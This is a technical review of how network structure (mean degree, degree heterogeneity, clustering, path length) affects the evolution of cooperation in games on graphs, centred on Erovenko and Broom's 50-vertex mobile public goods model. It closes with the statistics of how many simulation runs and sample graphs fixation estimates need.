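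On Erdős–Rényi graphs, starting with more cooperators made some vertices fluctuate that would otherwise have been pure defectors, but it didn't change the number of pure cooperators. On Barabási–Albert graphs above T = 1.7, the pure cooperators were almost exactly the vertices above a certain degree. Network structure therefore determined which vertices kept cooperating, and the starting share of cooperators mostly affected the others.

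This seems to conflict with Izquierdo and colleagues, who found that cooperation usually died out on Barabási–Albert graphs when 10% of the population cooperated at the start. The copying rule was the same, but S differed. With S = 0, a cooperating hub with two cooperators among its 20 neighbours earns 2, more than a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns at any T below 2. With Izquierdo and colleagues' S of −0.1875, the same hub earns less than any defector. A small penalty for cooperating with a defector can therefore determine whether a minority of cooperators survives.

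### More than the spread of degrees

The steps from Erdős–Rényi to Barabási–Albert also change who links to whom, because preferential attachment tends to connect hubs to one another. Santos and colleagues separated this effect from that of degree by comparing four kinds of graph, each with 10,000 vertices: complete graphs, "single-scale" graphs whose degrees stay near the average, Barabási–Albert graphs, and Barabási–Albert graphs whose links had been swapped without changing any vertex's degree. They used the same copying rule as Poncela and colleagues, summed each player's payoffs, started with half the players cooperating, and averaged ten runs on each of ten graphs.

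| Graph | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Cooperators die out | Cooperators die out when the loss from cooperating alone is large compared with the gain from cooperating together | Both strategies coexist |
| Single-scale | Some cooperators survive | Cooperators withstand larger losses | Defectors gain the upper hand only at higher T |
| Barabási–Albert after swaps | Both strategies coexist over a wider range | Cooperators survive still larger losses | Cooperators dominate at every T tested |
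| Barabási–Albert | Cooperators survive larger losses from meeting defectors | Cooperators eliminate defectors in cases where the swapped graphs had both | Defectors die out |

The first step in the table, from the complete graph to the single-scale graph, reduces the mean degree from 9,999 to 4, so the improvement could come entirely from having fewer neighbours. Random regular graphs with k = 4 would be a better baseline for testing heterogeneity. Poncela and colleagues cite earlier work in which Erdős–Rényi graphs supported clearly more cooperation than random regular ones, which is better evidence that a small spread of degrees can help under such rules.

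The other three kinds of graph all have a mean degree of 4. The last two also have identical lists of degrees, so the difference between them must come from how their vertices are connected. Clustering is an unlikely cause, because in a Barabási–Albert graph of this size and density only about 1% of pairs of neighbours of a vertex are linked to each other. Links between hubs are a more plausible explanation.

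### When unequal degrees reduce cooperation

Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion about heterogeneity. They simulated the donation game, a snowdrift game and the "sculling game", a coordination game that is a stag hunt for part of its range. Each graph had 10,000 vertices, and half the population cooperated at the start. Each result is an average of 50 runs of 10,000 generations. In each comparison, a random individual and a random neighbour each played one game with one of their own neighbours. The first then copied the second's strategy with a probability set by the Fermi rule.

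The cooperation index, used to compare whole graphs, is the long-run share of cooperators averaged over all values of c/b, or over the equivalent range in the sculling game. A large well-mixed population scores 0 in the donation game, 0.61 in the snowdrift game and 0.5 in the sculling game.

| Property | Effect on the cooperation index |
|---|---|
| Higher mean degree | Lower in all three games |
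| More unequal degrees | Lower in all three: highest on random regular graphs, lowest on Barabási–Albert graphs |
| More clustering, from 0 to 0.5 | Almost none |
| More assortativity | Higher in all three games |

Assortativity is the tendency of vertices to link to others of similar degree. Its coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and Iyer and Killingback tested values from −0.1 to 0.2 by rewiring Barabási–Albert graphs. They suggest that assortativity helps cooperation because it lets vertices with few neighbours form a connected group, sheltered from the hubs. Santos and colleagues instead argue that links between hubs help because the hubs sustain cooperation.

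Studies disagree about the effect of unequal degrees because they count payoffs differently. Poncela et al. and Santos et al. summed payoffs, which gives hubs their advantage, whereas Iyer and Killingback took each payoff from a single game.

In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network* (2006), Fu, Liu and Wang varied the spread of degrees in a small-world network and found the most cooperation at an intermediate spread. Testing only the smallest and largest spreads would miss this peak. The paper also reports that mean degree and the update rule affected cooperation.

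The disagreement about clustering is harder to resolve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Roca and colleagues found that clustering had little effect unless individuals copied the highest earner, so Iyer and Killingback agree with most of their results. But Roca and colleagues found a large benefit in the stag hunt, while Iyer and Killingback found none in the sculling game. The two studies again counted payoffs differently, and the triangles in their graphs were arranged differently. On a lattice, overlapping triangles extend across the entire graph, and Roca and colleagues argue that cooperation needs this to spread. Iyer and Killingback suggest that their clustered graphs had dense groups with few edges between them. Graphs with the same clustering coefficient can differ in how their triangles are arranged.

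### The degree at which cooperation collapses

In the donation game, Iyer and Killingback found that almost full cooperation changed rapidly to almost full defection when the mean degree reached about b/c + 1. Cooperation collapsed at a mean degree of about 11 when b/c was 10, and needed b/c above about 3 when the mean degree was 4. The change was sharpest on random regular graphs. In the snowdrift game, cooperation instead declined gradually towards the well-mixed level.

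Two of the real networks link physicists who have written papers together. They have almost the same clustering (0.64 and 0.68) and assortativity (0.20 in both), but their mean degrees are 5.3 and 23.2. Cooperation was appreciable on the first and low on the second, which is consistent with an effect of mean degree, although the networks also differ in size.

The threshold predicts cooperation on the Barabási–Albert graph used by Izquierdo and colleagues, where the mean degree was 4 and b/c was about 6.3, but the whole population defected when each individual played one random neighbour.

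This may depend on whether the two individuals being compared can play each other. When half the population cooperates on a random regular graph with k = 4, the pair approximation implies that a cooperator next to a defector has, on average, two cooperators among its other three neighbours, while the defector has one among its other three.

- If the two never play each other, the cooperator expects 2b/3 − c and the defector b/3. The cooperator is ahead when b/c exceeds 3, which is k − 1.
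- If they can, the defector has the cooperator as a fourth possible partner. Each then has two cooperators among four neighbours, so both expect b/2 in benefits, and the defector is ahead by c at every b/c.

The first calculation gives exactly Iyer and Killingback's threshold, but the second matches their description of the model, in which each individual can play any of its neighbours. Their simulation may have excluded games between competing neighbours. Until someone checks this, we can't assume their threshold holds for models that include those games.

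A higher mean degree can even favour cooperation if players have another reason to cooperate. In *The impact of heterogeneity on the co-evolution of cooperation and epidemic spreading* (2026), cooperation limits the spread of a disease. More contacts increase the risk of infection, and cooperation rose with mean degree on both Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

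1. **Fix the model.** Use the same N, mean degree, game, update rule, method of counting payoffs and starting state for every graph, except when mean degree is the property under test.
2. **Change one property.** Use a pair of constructions from the table below.
3. **Measure the graphs actually drawn.** For each one, report the mean degree, the standard deviation of the degrees, clustering, path length and assortativity next to its cooperation result.
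4. **Choose informative payoffs.** If everyone cooperates on both sets of graphs, or nobody does, the comparison cannot detect a difference.
5. **Repeat with another rule.** Switching from summed to averaged payoffs is a good first test.

| Property to test | Graphs to compare | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | Random regular graphs with different k | Path length, and clustering in small graphs |
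| Path length | A ring before and after a few degree-preserving swaps | Clustering, slightly |
| Clustering | A ring after a few swaps and after many | Path length, to some extent |
| Spread of degrees | A random regular graph and a configuration-model graph with Barabási–Albert degrees | Clustering, in small graphs |
| Who links to whom | A Barabási–Albert graph before and after many swaps | Assortativity and clustering together |

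The last column shows why step 3 is needed. These controls come close to changing one property at a time, but none does so exactly, especially in small graphs. On a ring with N = 50 and k = 6, a single swap moves two of the 150 edges and leaves about 96% of the triangles. Moving 15 edges leaves only about 73%, so clustering also changes substantially. Erovenko and Broom vary β on rings of this size and degree without fixing each vertex's degree, so a change in cooperation in their sweep cannot be attributed to clustering or path length alone.

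## A comparison of all four families on 50-vertex graphs

Most studies of cooperation on graphs cover only two or three of these families, and each uses its own game and copying rule. Erovenko and Broom tested all four in one model on 50-vertex graphs, starting from either a single mutant or an even split. In their model, individuals move around the graph, so an edge is a route between two places instead of a fixed partnership.

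The paper's 2023 preprint and 2024 accepted version report the same conclusions. The accepted version adds a defence of the game and details of how much cooperators move.

### Ten rounds of moving and playing

Each vertex is the home of one individual with two inherited traits. One is its strategy, cooperation or defection. The other is its staying propensity s, the probability that it stays where it is when alone, which takes one of eleven values from 0.01 to 0.99. Everyone starts at home, and each round has three steps:

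1. Each individual looks at the others on its vertex and counts the cooperators minus the defectors. Call the result g.
2. Each individual stays with probability s/(s + (1 − s) × 0.03^g). Those who leave go to a random neighbouring vertex, without knowing who will be there, and pay a movement cost λ.
3. All the individuals on a vertex play a public goods game, a group version of the donation game in which cooperators pay to produce a benefit for the others.

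The number 0.03 makes individuals very sensitive to company, as the staying probabilities show:

| Staying propensity s | With one defector | Alone | With one cooperator | With two cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.996 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.9997 | almost 1 |

Cooperators and defectors follow the same formula, so both stay with cooperators and leave defectors. If a cooperator and a defector with s = 0.2 meet alone, the cooperator almost always leaves and the defector usually stays. Two cooperators who meet usually stay together.

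In the game, everyone receives a base payoff of 1. A cooperator pays c = 0.04 and produces a reward of 0.4, which the other members of its group share equally. An individual's payoff for the round is therefore

1 + 0.4 × (share of the others who cooperate) − 0.04 if it cooperates − λ if it has just moved.

In a group of three cooperators and one defector, two of each cooperator's three companions cooperate, so it earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 − 0.04, or about 1.23. If it has just arrived and λ = 0.3, it earns 0.93. The defector has three cooperating companions and earns 1.4. If one of the cooperators had defected instead, it would have earned 1.27, which is 0.04 more, and this gain is the same in a group of any size.

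Only the proportion of cooperators in a group matters, so two cooperators with no defectors earn 1.36 each, the same as ten cooperators would. A lone cooperator earns 0.96 after the 0.04 cost, while a lone defector earns 1. In other versions of the game, lone cooperators bear no cost or cooperators share in their own contribution. Erovenko and Broom chose the harsher option in both cases, and argue that if cooperation evolves in their game, it will also evolve in the milder ones.

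Each individual's fitness is the sum of its payoffs over ten rounds. Two cooperators who spend all ten rounds together without moving each have a fitness of 13.6, while a defector who spends them alone has a fitness of 10. Differences of this size are far from the weak-selection limit, so the formulas for critical ratios do not apply.

### Replacement at home

Everyone then returns home, as African wild dogs do to breed after ranging for food. The update rule is a form of birth-death updating. One individual becomes the parent, with probability proportional to its fitness. Everyone then has one more chance to move, staying home with probability s and otherwise going to a random neighbouring vertex. The resulting groups determine whom the offspring replaces. If the parent is alone, its offspring replaces it and nothing changes. Otherwise, the offspring replaces a random other member of the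 parent's group. An offspring can therefore settle at most two edges from its parent.

Individuals who travel more meet more potential victims, so the chances of replacement change as staying propensities evolve. But for any two individuals, the chance of meeting as parent and victim is the same whichever one is the parent. A neutral mutant therefore has a fixation probability of exactly 1/50 from every starting vertex, including a hub, whereas under ordinary birth-death updating on a star the probability depends on the starting vertex.

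Many updates change nothing. In a population of defectors with s = 0.99 on a random regular graph, the parent is alone about 98% of the time. This probably adds to the amount of computation the simulations need.

### The design

Erovenko and Broom ran five sweeps, each with ten values of one parameter:

- Barabási–Albert: m from 1 to 10
- Erdős–Rényi: p from 0.1 to 1
- random regular: k from 3 to 12
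- Watts–Strogatz with k = 6: β from 0 to 0.9
- Watts–Strogatz with β = 0.1: even k from 4 to 22

They drew ten sample graphs for each value and tested ten movement costs, from 0 to 0.9, which makes 500 settings.

The single-mutant test assumes that strategies mutate much more rarely than staying propensities, so residents settle on their best staying propensity before a mutant with the other strategy appears. Defectors have no reason to move when everyone defects, so resident defectors always settle on 0.99. Resident cooperators need to find one another, but each move lowers their payoff. Their best staying propensity rises with λ, from 0.01 to 0.6 on Barabási–Albert graphs and from 0.2 to 0.7 on random regular and Watts–Strogatz graphs.

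The mutant can have any of the eleven staying propensities, and it is judged by the one with the highest fixation probability. Each probability is estimated from 100,000 runs, 10,000 on each sample graph. A mutant counts as favoured if its estimated fixation probability is above 0.02088, which is two standard errors above 1/50. This margin accounts for randomness in the runs but not for the choice of sample graphs.

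In the half-and-half test, both traits mutate at similar rates. The 25 cooperators and 25 defectors have staying propensities such that neither type could do better by changing its own. Each setting has 10,000 runs, and selection counts as neutral if cooperators take over in 49% to 51% of them.

If each of the eleven staying propensities had its own 100,000 runs, the single-mutant tests alone took about 1.1 billion runs. In the preprint, Erovenko and Broom estimated that the computing and analysis for such a project take about six months using a computing cluster. In the accepted version, they omit this estimate and say only that larger graphs and more parameter values would have required too much computation.

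Neither version explains what happened to disconnected Erdős–Rényi samples at p = 0.1. The team presumably replaced or repaired them.

### Three reference graphs

The results for the four families are easiest to understand when compared with those for three simple graphs. Erovenko, Bauer and colleagues (2019) ran the same model on the complete graph, the circle (a ring where everyone has two neighbours) and the star in *The effect of network topology on optimal exploration strategies*. The table gives the movement costs that Erovenko and Broom report for each result at N = 50.

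| Graph | Single mutant | Half and half |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0–0.2: favours cooperators; 0.3–0.9: opposes change | 0–0.8: favours cooperators; 0.9: favours defectors |
| Circle | 0–0.3: favours cooperators; 0.4–0.9: favours defectors | 0: neutral; 0.1–0.4: favours cooperators; 0.5–0.9: favours defectors |
| Star | 0–0.3: favours change; 0.4–0.9: favours defectors | 0–0.3 and 0.8–0.9: favours defectors; 0.4–0.7: neutral |

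Cooperators do best on the complete graph and worst on the star. In the ordinary donation game, the complete graph gives defectors a permanent advantage, but in this model cooperators can find one another by moving.

For the circle, the single-mutant result at a movement cost of 0.4 is uncertain. The 2019 paper and one passage of the 2024 paper report that selection favours cooperators there. The 2024 paper's stricter margin could explain why a lone cooperator no longer counts as favoured, but not why a lone defector now does. On the star, the range in which selection favours change ends at 0.4 in the 2019 paper and at 0.3 in the 2024 paper, and the stricter margin is enough to explain the difference.

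Erovenko and colleagues concluded that movement cost determines whether a population of defectors can resist cooperators, while the graph determines whether a population of cooperators can resist defectors. A lone cooperator succeeds on the complete graph, the circle and the star when the movement cost is low, and fails on all three when it is high. At N = 50, a lone defector's fixation probability never exceeds 1/N on the complete graph, exceeds it at high movement costs on the circle, and always exceeds it on the star.

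### Single mutants on the four families

In all four families, the verdicts match the complete graph's once the mean degree is high enough. The next table shows where this happens in each sweep, along with properties measured on the sample graphs. Degree centralisation is 0 when all degrees are equal and 1 for a star.

| Sweep | Sparsest or least rewired graphs | First match with the complete graph | Mean degree | Centralisation | Clustering | Path length |
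|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barabási–Albert | Similar to the star | m = 6 | 10.56 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.86 |
| Erdős–Rényi | Already close to the complete graph | p = 0.2 | 9.79 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.91 |
| Random regular | Closest to the circle | k = 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.32 |
| Watts–Strogatz, β = 0.1 | Very close to the circle | k = 12 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| Watts–Strogatz, k = 6 | Same as the circle | None | – | – | – | – |

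The three highest thresholds are closer than they look, because the sweeps test parameter values in steps. For Barabási–Albert graphs, the last value without a match is m = 5 (mean degree 9), so the change occurs between mean degrees of 9 and 10.56. For Watts–Strogatz graphs with β = 0.1, it occurs between 10 and 12. Erovenko and Broom also tested Erdős–Rényi graphs at every hundredth between p = 0.11 and p = 0.19, and the match began only at p = 0.2. Only the random regular graphs change at a clearly lower mean degree, between 5 and 6.

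**Barabási–Albert.** With m = 1, the graph is a tree with a few hubs, and selection favours the same outcomes as on the star, with one exception. At λ = 0.2, it favours cooperators instead of change, because a lone defector's fixation probability falls just below 1/N. As the movement cost λ rises, that probability increases gradually from 0.04 to 0.05 on the star, but on the tree it falls until λ = 0.2 and then rises steeply. Larger m sharply lowers a lone defector's fixation probability at intermediate and high movement costs.

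**Erdős–Rényi.** The verdicts hardly change with p, and most of the change in fixation probabilities happens between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2.

On random regular graphs with k = 3, selection favours cooperators at low movement costs and defectors at high ones, as on the circle, but at intermediate costs it opposes either type replacing the other. At costs above 0.3, a lone defector is much less likely to take over than on the circle. As k rises, the range of costs at which selection favours defectors shrinks and then disappears.

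On Watts–Strogatz networks with k = 6 and no rewiring, selection favours cooperators at movement costs up to 0.4 and defectors above that. Rewiring removes the range of costs where defectors are favoured and slightly narrows the range where cooperators are. The results stop changing once the rewiring probability β reaches 0.2. They come close to those for the complete graph but never match them exactly.

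Erovenko and Broom attribute the Watts–Strogatz networks' failure to match the complete graph to their constant mean degree, and suggest that path length may also play a part because it stops falling at intermediate β. Neither can be the whole explanation, because random regular graphs with k = 6 do match the complete graph, although they have the same mean degree and nearly the same path length as a heavily rewired ring. The remaining difference seems to favour cooperators. At every movement cost up to 0.5, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over on a Watts–Strogatz network with β = 0.3 than on the complete graph.

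In every family, adding edges either slightly lowered a lone cooperator's fixation probability or left it unchanged. A higher degree benefits cooperators mainly once they are established, because it makes it harder for defectors to invade.

### Half-and-half starts

In the half-and-half test, which combines invading and resisting, a higher mean degree either raised the cooperators' chance of taking over or left it unchanged.

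| Sweep | Sparsest or least rewired graphs | Match with the complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Barabási–Albert | Favours cooperators only at intermediate movement costs | Nearly, at m = 10 |
| Erdős–Rényi | Already the same as the complete graph | From p = 0.1 |
| Random regular | Favours cooperators up to a cost of about 0.6 | From k = 10 |
| Watts–Strogatz, β = 0.1 | Similar to the circle | From k = 18 |
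| Watts–Strogatz, k = 6 | Favours cooperators at low and intermediate costs | Nearly, from β = 0.4 |

The match has two exceptions. On Barabási–Albert graphs, selection is neutral at λ = 0.9, where the complete graph favours defectors, and it remains neutral up to m = 20. On Watts–Strogatz graphs with k = 6, selection is neutral at λ = 0.8, where the complete graph favours cooperators. Erovenko and Broom attribute such differences to fixation probabilities close to 1/2, where a small shift changes the result. On Erdős–Rényi graphs at λ = 0.9, they needed extra runs to establish that selection favours defectors.

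No graph in this test behaved like the star, not even the Barabási–Albert trees. But a match generally required more neighbours than in the single-mutant test, except on Erdős–Rényi graphs. The paper's subtitle says that topology matters only for low-degree networks. In a population of 50, "low-degree" has to include a lightly rewired ring where everyone is connected to 16 others, a third of the population. The limit may be different in larger populations.

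### Hubs, clustering and short paths

Erovenko and Broom explain the results by where cooperators gather and what happens when defectors find them. On a star, cooperators meet fastest by going to the centre. Resident cooperators on this graph evolve the lowest staying propensity, 0.01, whatever the movement cost, and so do mutant defectors at every cost but the highest. Defectors can therefore always find cooperators by going to the centre. A complete graph has no such meeting place. Cooperators who leave an exploited group are still one step from one another and can regroup elsewhere, while the defectors have to search again and incur the movement cost each time they move.

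Under the staying formula, hubs may also be dangerous because cooperators in a large group at a hub stay with a defector they would usually leave in a small group. If one defector joins two cooperators, each cooperator has one cooperating and one defecting companion, so g = 0 and it stays with probability s. With s = 0.2, it usually leaves. If the defector joins ten cooperators, each has nine cooperating companions and one defecting companion, so g = 8. They all stay, and the defector collects 0.4 in every round.

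On Barabási–Albert graphs with m = 6, the hubs are still large, but Erovenko and Broom argue that higher clustering and more neighbours compensate for them by letting cooperators who leave a hub regroup quickly elsewhere. On random regular graphs, where clustering is as low as 0.09, they point instead to short paths, which let fleeing cooperators spread out.

The evidence that high clustering protects cooperators is weak. Erovenko and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019, based on three graphs that also differ greatly in degree. The Watts–Strogatz sweep is a better test. An unrewired ring with k = 6 has a clustering coefficient of 0.6, yet its verdicts match those of the circle, where clustering is 0. A random regular graph with k = 6 has a clustering coefficient of 0.09, and its verdicts match those of the complete graph. Degree cannot explain the difference, since it is the same on both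 graphs, but the average path is twice as long on the ring (4.6 against 2.3). Short paths without a dominant hub fit these results better than clustering does.

Under death-birth updating and weak selection, these two graphs both have a critical ratio of 7.58. When individuals can move, a lone cooperator has a chance on the ring at higher movement costs than on the random regular graph, but the random regular graph protects established cooperators much better.

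In the accepted version, Erovenko and Broom also consider the spectral gap, which measures how quickly a random walk's position becomes independent of its starting point. They drop it because it rises with mean degree and seemed to add nothing. It could still help distinguish graphs of equal degree. With 50 vertices and k = 6, the gap is about 0.04 on the ring and roughly 0.3 on a random regular graph.

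### Why more neighbours can help

In games between fixed neighbours, cooperators rely on being born near one another and lose another c for each extra neighbour. Cooperators who can move lose c only once per round, whatever their degree, and can end up together even if they were born far apart, because they stay with cooperators and leave defectors. Extra edges give them more escape routes when defectors arrive. On the circle, a defector who leaves the same vertex as a fleeing cooperator takes the same edge half the time, compared with one time in six when k = 6. Cooperators who separate by taking different edges can join others if most of the population cooperates.

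Pires, Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism*, gave the same general explanation and tested it by reducing the ten rounds to one, so that individuals had no time to react to the others they met. The familiar difference between update rules returned, most clearly on the circle. With a large enough reward, cooperation evolved under death-birth updating but not under birth-death updating.

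The number of rounds also affects the comparison between graphs. Erovenko and colleagues found that with 25 rounds instead of ten, selection favoured a lone cooperator at movement costs up to 0.5 on the complete graph and up to 0.8 on the circle. Defectors won on the circle only at the very highest costs. With five rounds, selection favoured defectors at almost every cost on the circle, and at high costs even on the complete graph. On the star, both changes hurt lone cooperators, because more rounds give resident defectors more time to reach the centre and fewer rounds give cooperators less time to profit from meeting there.

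A larger reward helped cooperators on all three graphs. Erovenko and Broom kept ten rounds and a reward of 0.4 throughout their study of the four families, assuming that changing these values would have similar effects there. The mean degrees at which the families match the complete graph could well differ for other values.

### Six update rules

Pires and colleagues repeated the 2019 study with six update rules. Two pick the parent before the individual that dies, two pick them in the opposite order, and two pick both at once. In each pair, fitness affects birth under one rule and death under the other.

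Each graph showed mostly the same pattern under all six evolutionary dynamics. On the complete graph, whichever strategy was established tended to resist invasion. The circle favoured cooperators at low movement costs and defectors at high ones, and a single defector could always invade on the star. Cooperators did slightly better when fitness affected birth rather than death. When it affected death, selection could favour defectors on the complete graph at movement costs of 0.8 and above, even with 50 vertices.

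Birth-death updating was among the best rules for cooperators here, although it never favours cooperation under weak selection on a regular graph with fixed neighbours. Death-birth updating mainly magnified selection, whether it favoured or opposed cooperators. On the circle, fixation probabilities that were above neutral were more than 50% higher under death-birth updating than under most of the other rules.

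The star with a half-and-half start was the main exception. Fixation probabilities there were close to 1/2. Selection favoured cooperators at some intermediate movement costs under birth-death updating, but favoured defectors at every cost in large populations under death-birth updating. Stable staying propensities usually did not exist in this case, so the team approximated them, which may have added to the variation.

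Pires and colleagues tested only the three reference graphs. The results for the four random families cover only one update rule. Sparse Barabási–Albert graphs are the most likely to behave differently under another rule, because they most resemble the star graph.

### Who meets whom

Results from related models with simpler movement suggest that standard graph measures may not provide the explanation. In the "territorial raider" model, individuals visit neighbouring vertices and return home, but don't react to the individuals they meet. An individual with d neighbouring vertices stays at home with probability h/(h + d) and visits each neighbouring vertex with probability 1/(h + d), where h is the same for everyone. *Dynamics of multiplayer games on complex networks using territorial interactions*, by Pattni, Broom and Schimit, used this kind of model to compare a wide range of population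 structures.

Schimit, Pereira and Broom (2022), in *Good predictors for the fixation probability on complex networks of multi-player games*, report that two quantities predicted fixation well in that earlier work:

- **Temperature** is the chance that an individual's place goes to someone else's offspring when that individual's turn for replacement comes. It is low for individuals who spend much of their time alone.
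- **Mean group size** is the average size of the group that an individual finds itself in. If six individuals form groups of one, one and four, the average group has two members, but the average individual is in a group of three.

Schimit and colleagues then tested four update rules on Barabási–Albert graphs with 20 vertices. They varied m and the strength of preferential attachment, so some graphs were close to stars. The study covered 48,000 cases across three games, with 50,000 runs each. A quadratic formula in temperature and mean group size again predicted fixation best. Clustering, path length, density and diameter were each poor predictors alone, and adding them to the formula did not really improve it. In the public goods game, group size mattered alongside temperature, and under death-birth updating it mattered more.

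These individuals cannot leave a bad group, so the same formula may not work in Erovenko and Broom's model. But both quantities are easy to record there too, and they would show directly whether hubs harm cooperators by drawing them into large groups, whereas centralisation and clustering give only indirect evidence.

In *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, Pires and Broom analysed populations whose members almost always stay within their own community. In the limit of nearly isolated communities, the outcome does not depend on how the network connects them.

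## How many runs and how many graphs

Erovenko and Broom estimate each fixation probability from 100,000 runs, 10,000 on each of ten sample graphs, by taking the fraction in which the mutant takes over. This fraction would have been slightly different with other random numbers or ten other graphs. Whether a fraction of 0.021 differs meaningfully from 1/50 depends on how much each of these changes would alter it.

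### The error from a limited number of runs

Each run ends in fixation, which counts as 1, or extinction, which counts as 0. If the fixation probability is ρ, the result of one run has variance ρ(1 − ρ), and the average of n independent runs has standard error

√(ρ(1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.02 and n = 100,000 runs, the standard error is √(0.0196/100,000), or 0.00044. Erovenko and Broom's cut-off, 0.02088, is two standard errors above the neutral value of 1/50. A neutral mutant's estimated fixation probability exceeds it by chance about 2.3% of the time.

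A cut-off that rarely lets neutral mutants through can still miss mutants that selection favours. The chance of detecting a real effect is called power. If the true fixation probability is 0.021, a rise of 5% over neutral, the estimate passes the cut-off only about 60% of the time. For 80% power, the true value must lie 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, and so 2.84 standard errors above 1/50. Writing d for the rise to be detected, the number of runs is

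n = 2.84² × ρ(1 − ρ)/d².

For d = 0.001 this gives about 158,000 runs.

| Rise over 1/50 | True fixation probability | Runs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0220 | 40,000 |
| 5% | 0.0210 | 158,000 |
| 2% | 0.0204 | 1 million |
| 1% | 0.0202 | 4 million |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. In the earlier example of imitation updating on a random regular graph with k = 6 and b = 10, the fixation probability was 0.0198, compared with the neutral value of 0.0200. A simulation would need several million runs to show reliably whether the probability is above or below neutral.

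In *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) continue simulating until the number of runs exceeds ρ(1 − ρ)/(δε²), where ρ is the fixation probability, estimated from the runs so far. This is meant to keep the chance of an error larger than ε below δ. For ρ = 0.02, ε = 0.001 and δ = 5%, it requires 392,000 runs. The usual normal approximation gives about 75,000, and they acknowledge that their inequality is very conservative. However, the rule can stop a simulation too early when fixation is rare. They suggest estimating ρ from an initial batch of 100 or more runs, but at ρ = 0.02 a batch of exactly 100 contains no fixations 13% of the time. The estimate is then 0, so the simulation stops after the initial batch. An initial batch of 1,000 practically removes this risk.

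They also note that the number of runs needed for a given ε does not depend on population size, but comparisons with 1/N need an ε that shrinks with 1/N. Detecting a 5% rise over the neutral value of 1/N takes about 3,230 × (N − 1) runs, or 1.6 million at N = 500.

The half-and-half test in the 50-vertex study uses 10,000 runs, so its standard error is 0.5 percentage points. If the cooperators' true chance is 51%, the upper edge of the neutral band, the result is "neutral" about half the time.

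### The error from a limited number of graphs

The binomial formula treats all 100,000 runs as draws with the same fixation probability. But 10,000 runs on one Barabási–Albert graph share that graph's hubs, and another graph with the same m may suit cooperators better. With G graphs and n runs in total, split equally, the variance of the overall average is approximately

(variance between graphs)/G + ρ(1 − ρ)/n.

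Suppose, for illustration, that the true fixation probability varies between graphs with a standard deviation of 0.002. With ten graphs, this variation contributes a standard error of 0.002/√10, or 0.00063. That is larger than the 0.00044 from the runs, and more runs on the same graphs would not reduce it. The combined standard error is √(0.00063² + 0.00044²), or 0.00077.

If a family's average fixation probability is exactly 1/50 but its graphs differ by this much, the average over ten graphs exceeds the 0.02088 cut-off about 13% of the time, not 2.3%. More runs raise this false-positive rate if the cut-off ignores variation between graphs. With a million runs on ten graphs, a cut-off two binomial standard errors above neutral is only 0.02028, and the average exceeds it about a third of the time.

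The real spread between graphs depends on the family and the model. It is zero for the complete graph and the unrewired ring, because every sample is the same graph. It is also zero for a neutral mutant in Erovenko and Broom's model, and almost zero on random regular graphs under weak selection and death-birth updating. There is good reason to expect a spread in other cases, because Allen and colleagues found that critical ratios vary considerably among graphs with the same mean degree.

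Per-graph results show how much the estimates vary from graph to graph. With ten graphs and 10,000 runs on each, chance alone gives the estimates a standard deviation of 0.0014. If the graphs' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.002, the expected standard deviation of the estimates rises to 0.0024. A standard chi-squared test would detect this extra variation about four times in five, so ten graphs are enough to detect it but not to measure it precisely.

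### Dividing a fixed budget

The next table keeps the illustrative spread of 0.002 and N = 50.

| Graphs | Runs per graph | Total runs | Error from graphs | Error from runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.00063 | 0.00044 | 0.00077 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00063 | 0.00014 | 0.00065 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.00020 | 0.00044 | 0.00049 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.00006 | 0.00044 | 0.00045 |
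| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00006 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |

Spreading 100,000 runs over 100 graphs gives a smaller error than spreading a million runs over ten. The last row shows the design used by Ohtsuki and colleagues, who drew a new graph every thousand runs.

The best division depends on what a new graph costs. If drawing and preparing one takes as much computing as a runs, the error for a given budget is smallest with

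(standard deviation of one run/standard deviation between graphs) × √a

runs on each graph. One run has a standard deviation of √0.0196 = 0.14, so the ratio here is 0.14/0.002 = 70. If a graph costs as much as one run, 70 runs per graph is best. If it costs as much as 100 runs, the best number is 700. Using 10,000 runs per graph would be optimal only if each graph cost as much as 20,000 runs, and generating a 50-vertex graph takes a computer a fraction of a second.

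A researcher can draw a new graph for every run. Each run is then an independent draw from the whole family of graphs, so the plain binomial formula gives the correct error for the family average. But with only one run per graph, the researcher can't measure how much the graphs differ or tell which of their properties matter. A hundred graphs with a thousand runs each is a reasonable compromise.

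Faster runs also help. Hindersin and colleagues speed up their simulations of well-mixed populations by skipping the steps in which nothing changes. A similar shortcut is possible in Erovenko and Broom's model, because whom an offspring can replace depends on the groups that form in the replacement phase, which do not depend on payoffs. A program could therefore form these groups first and simulate the ten rounds of moving and playing only if some group contains both types. For a lone mutant on a random regular graph where everyone has a staying propensity of 0.99, this would skip the rounds in about 98% of updates. It would save much less for mutants that move a lot.

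### These ten graphs, or the family?

Researchers can draw at least three different conclusions from the same simulations:

- Averaged over these ten graphs, a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/50.
- Averaged over all graphs that this procedure generates, it exceeds 1/50.
- On most graphs that this procedure generates, it exceeds 1/50.

The binomial error is enough for the claim about these ten graphs. For a claim about the family average, the error must also include the variation between graphs. The claim about most graphs is about a proportion, which can't be inferred from the average alone. If the family average is 0.021 and the graphs' values are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.002, about 31% of the graphs are below 0.02.

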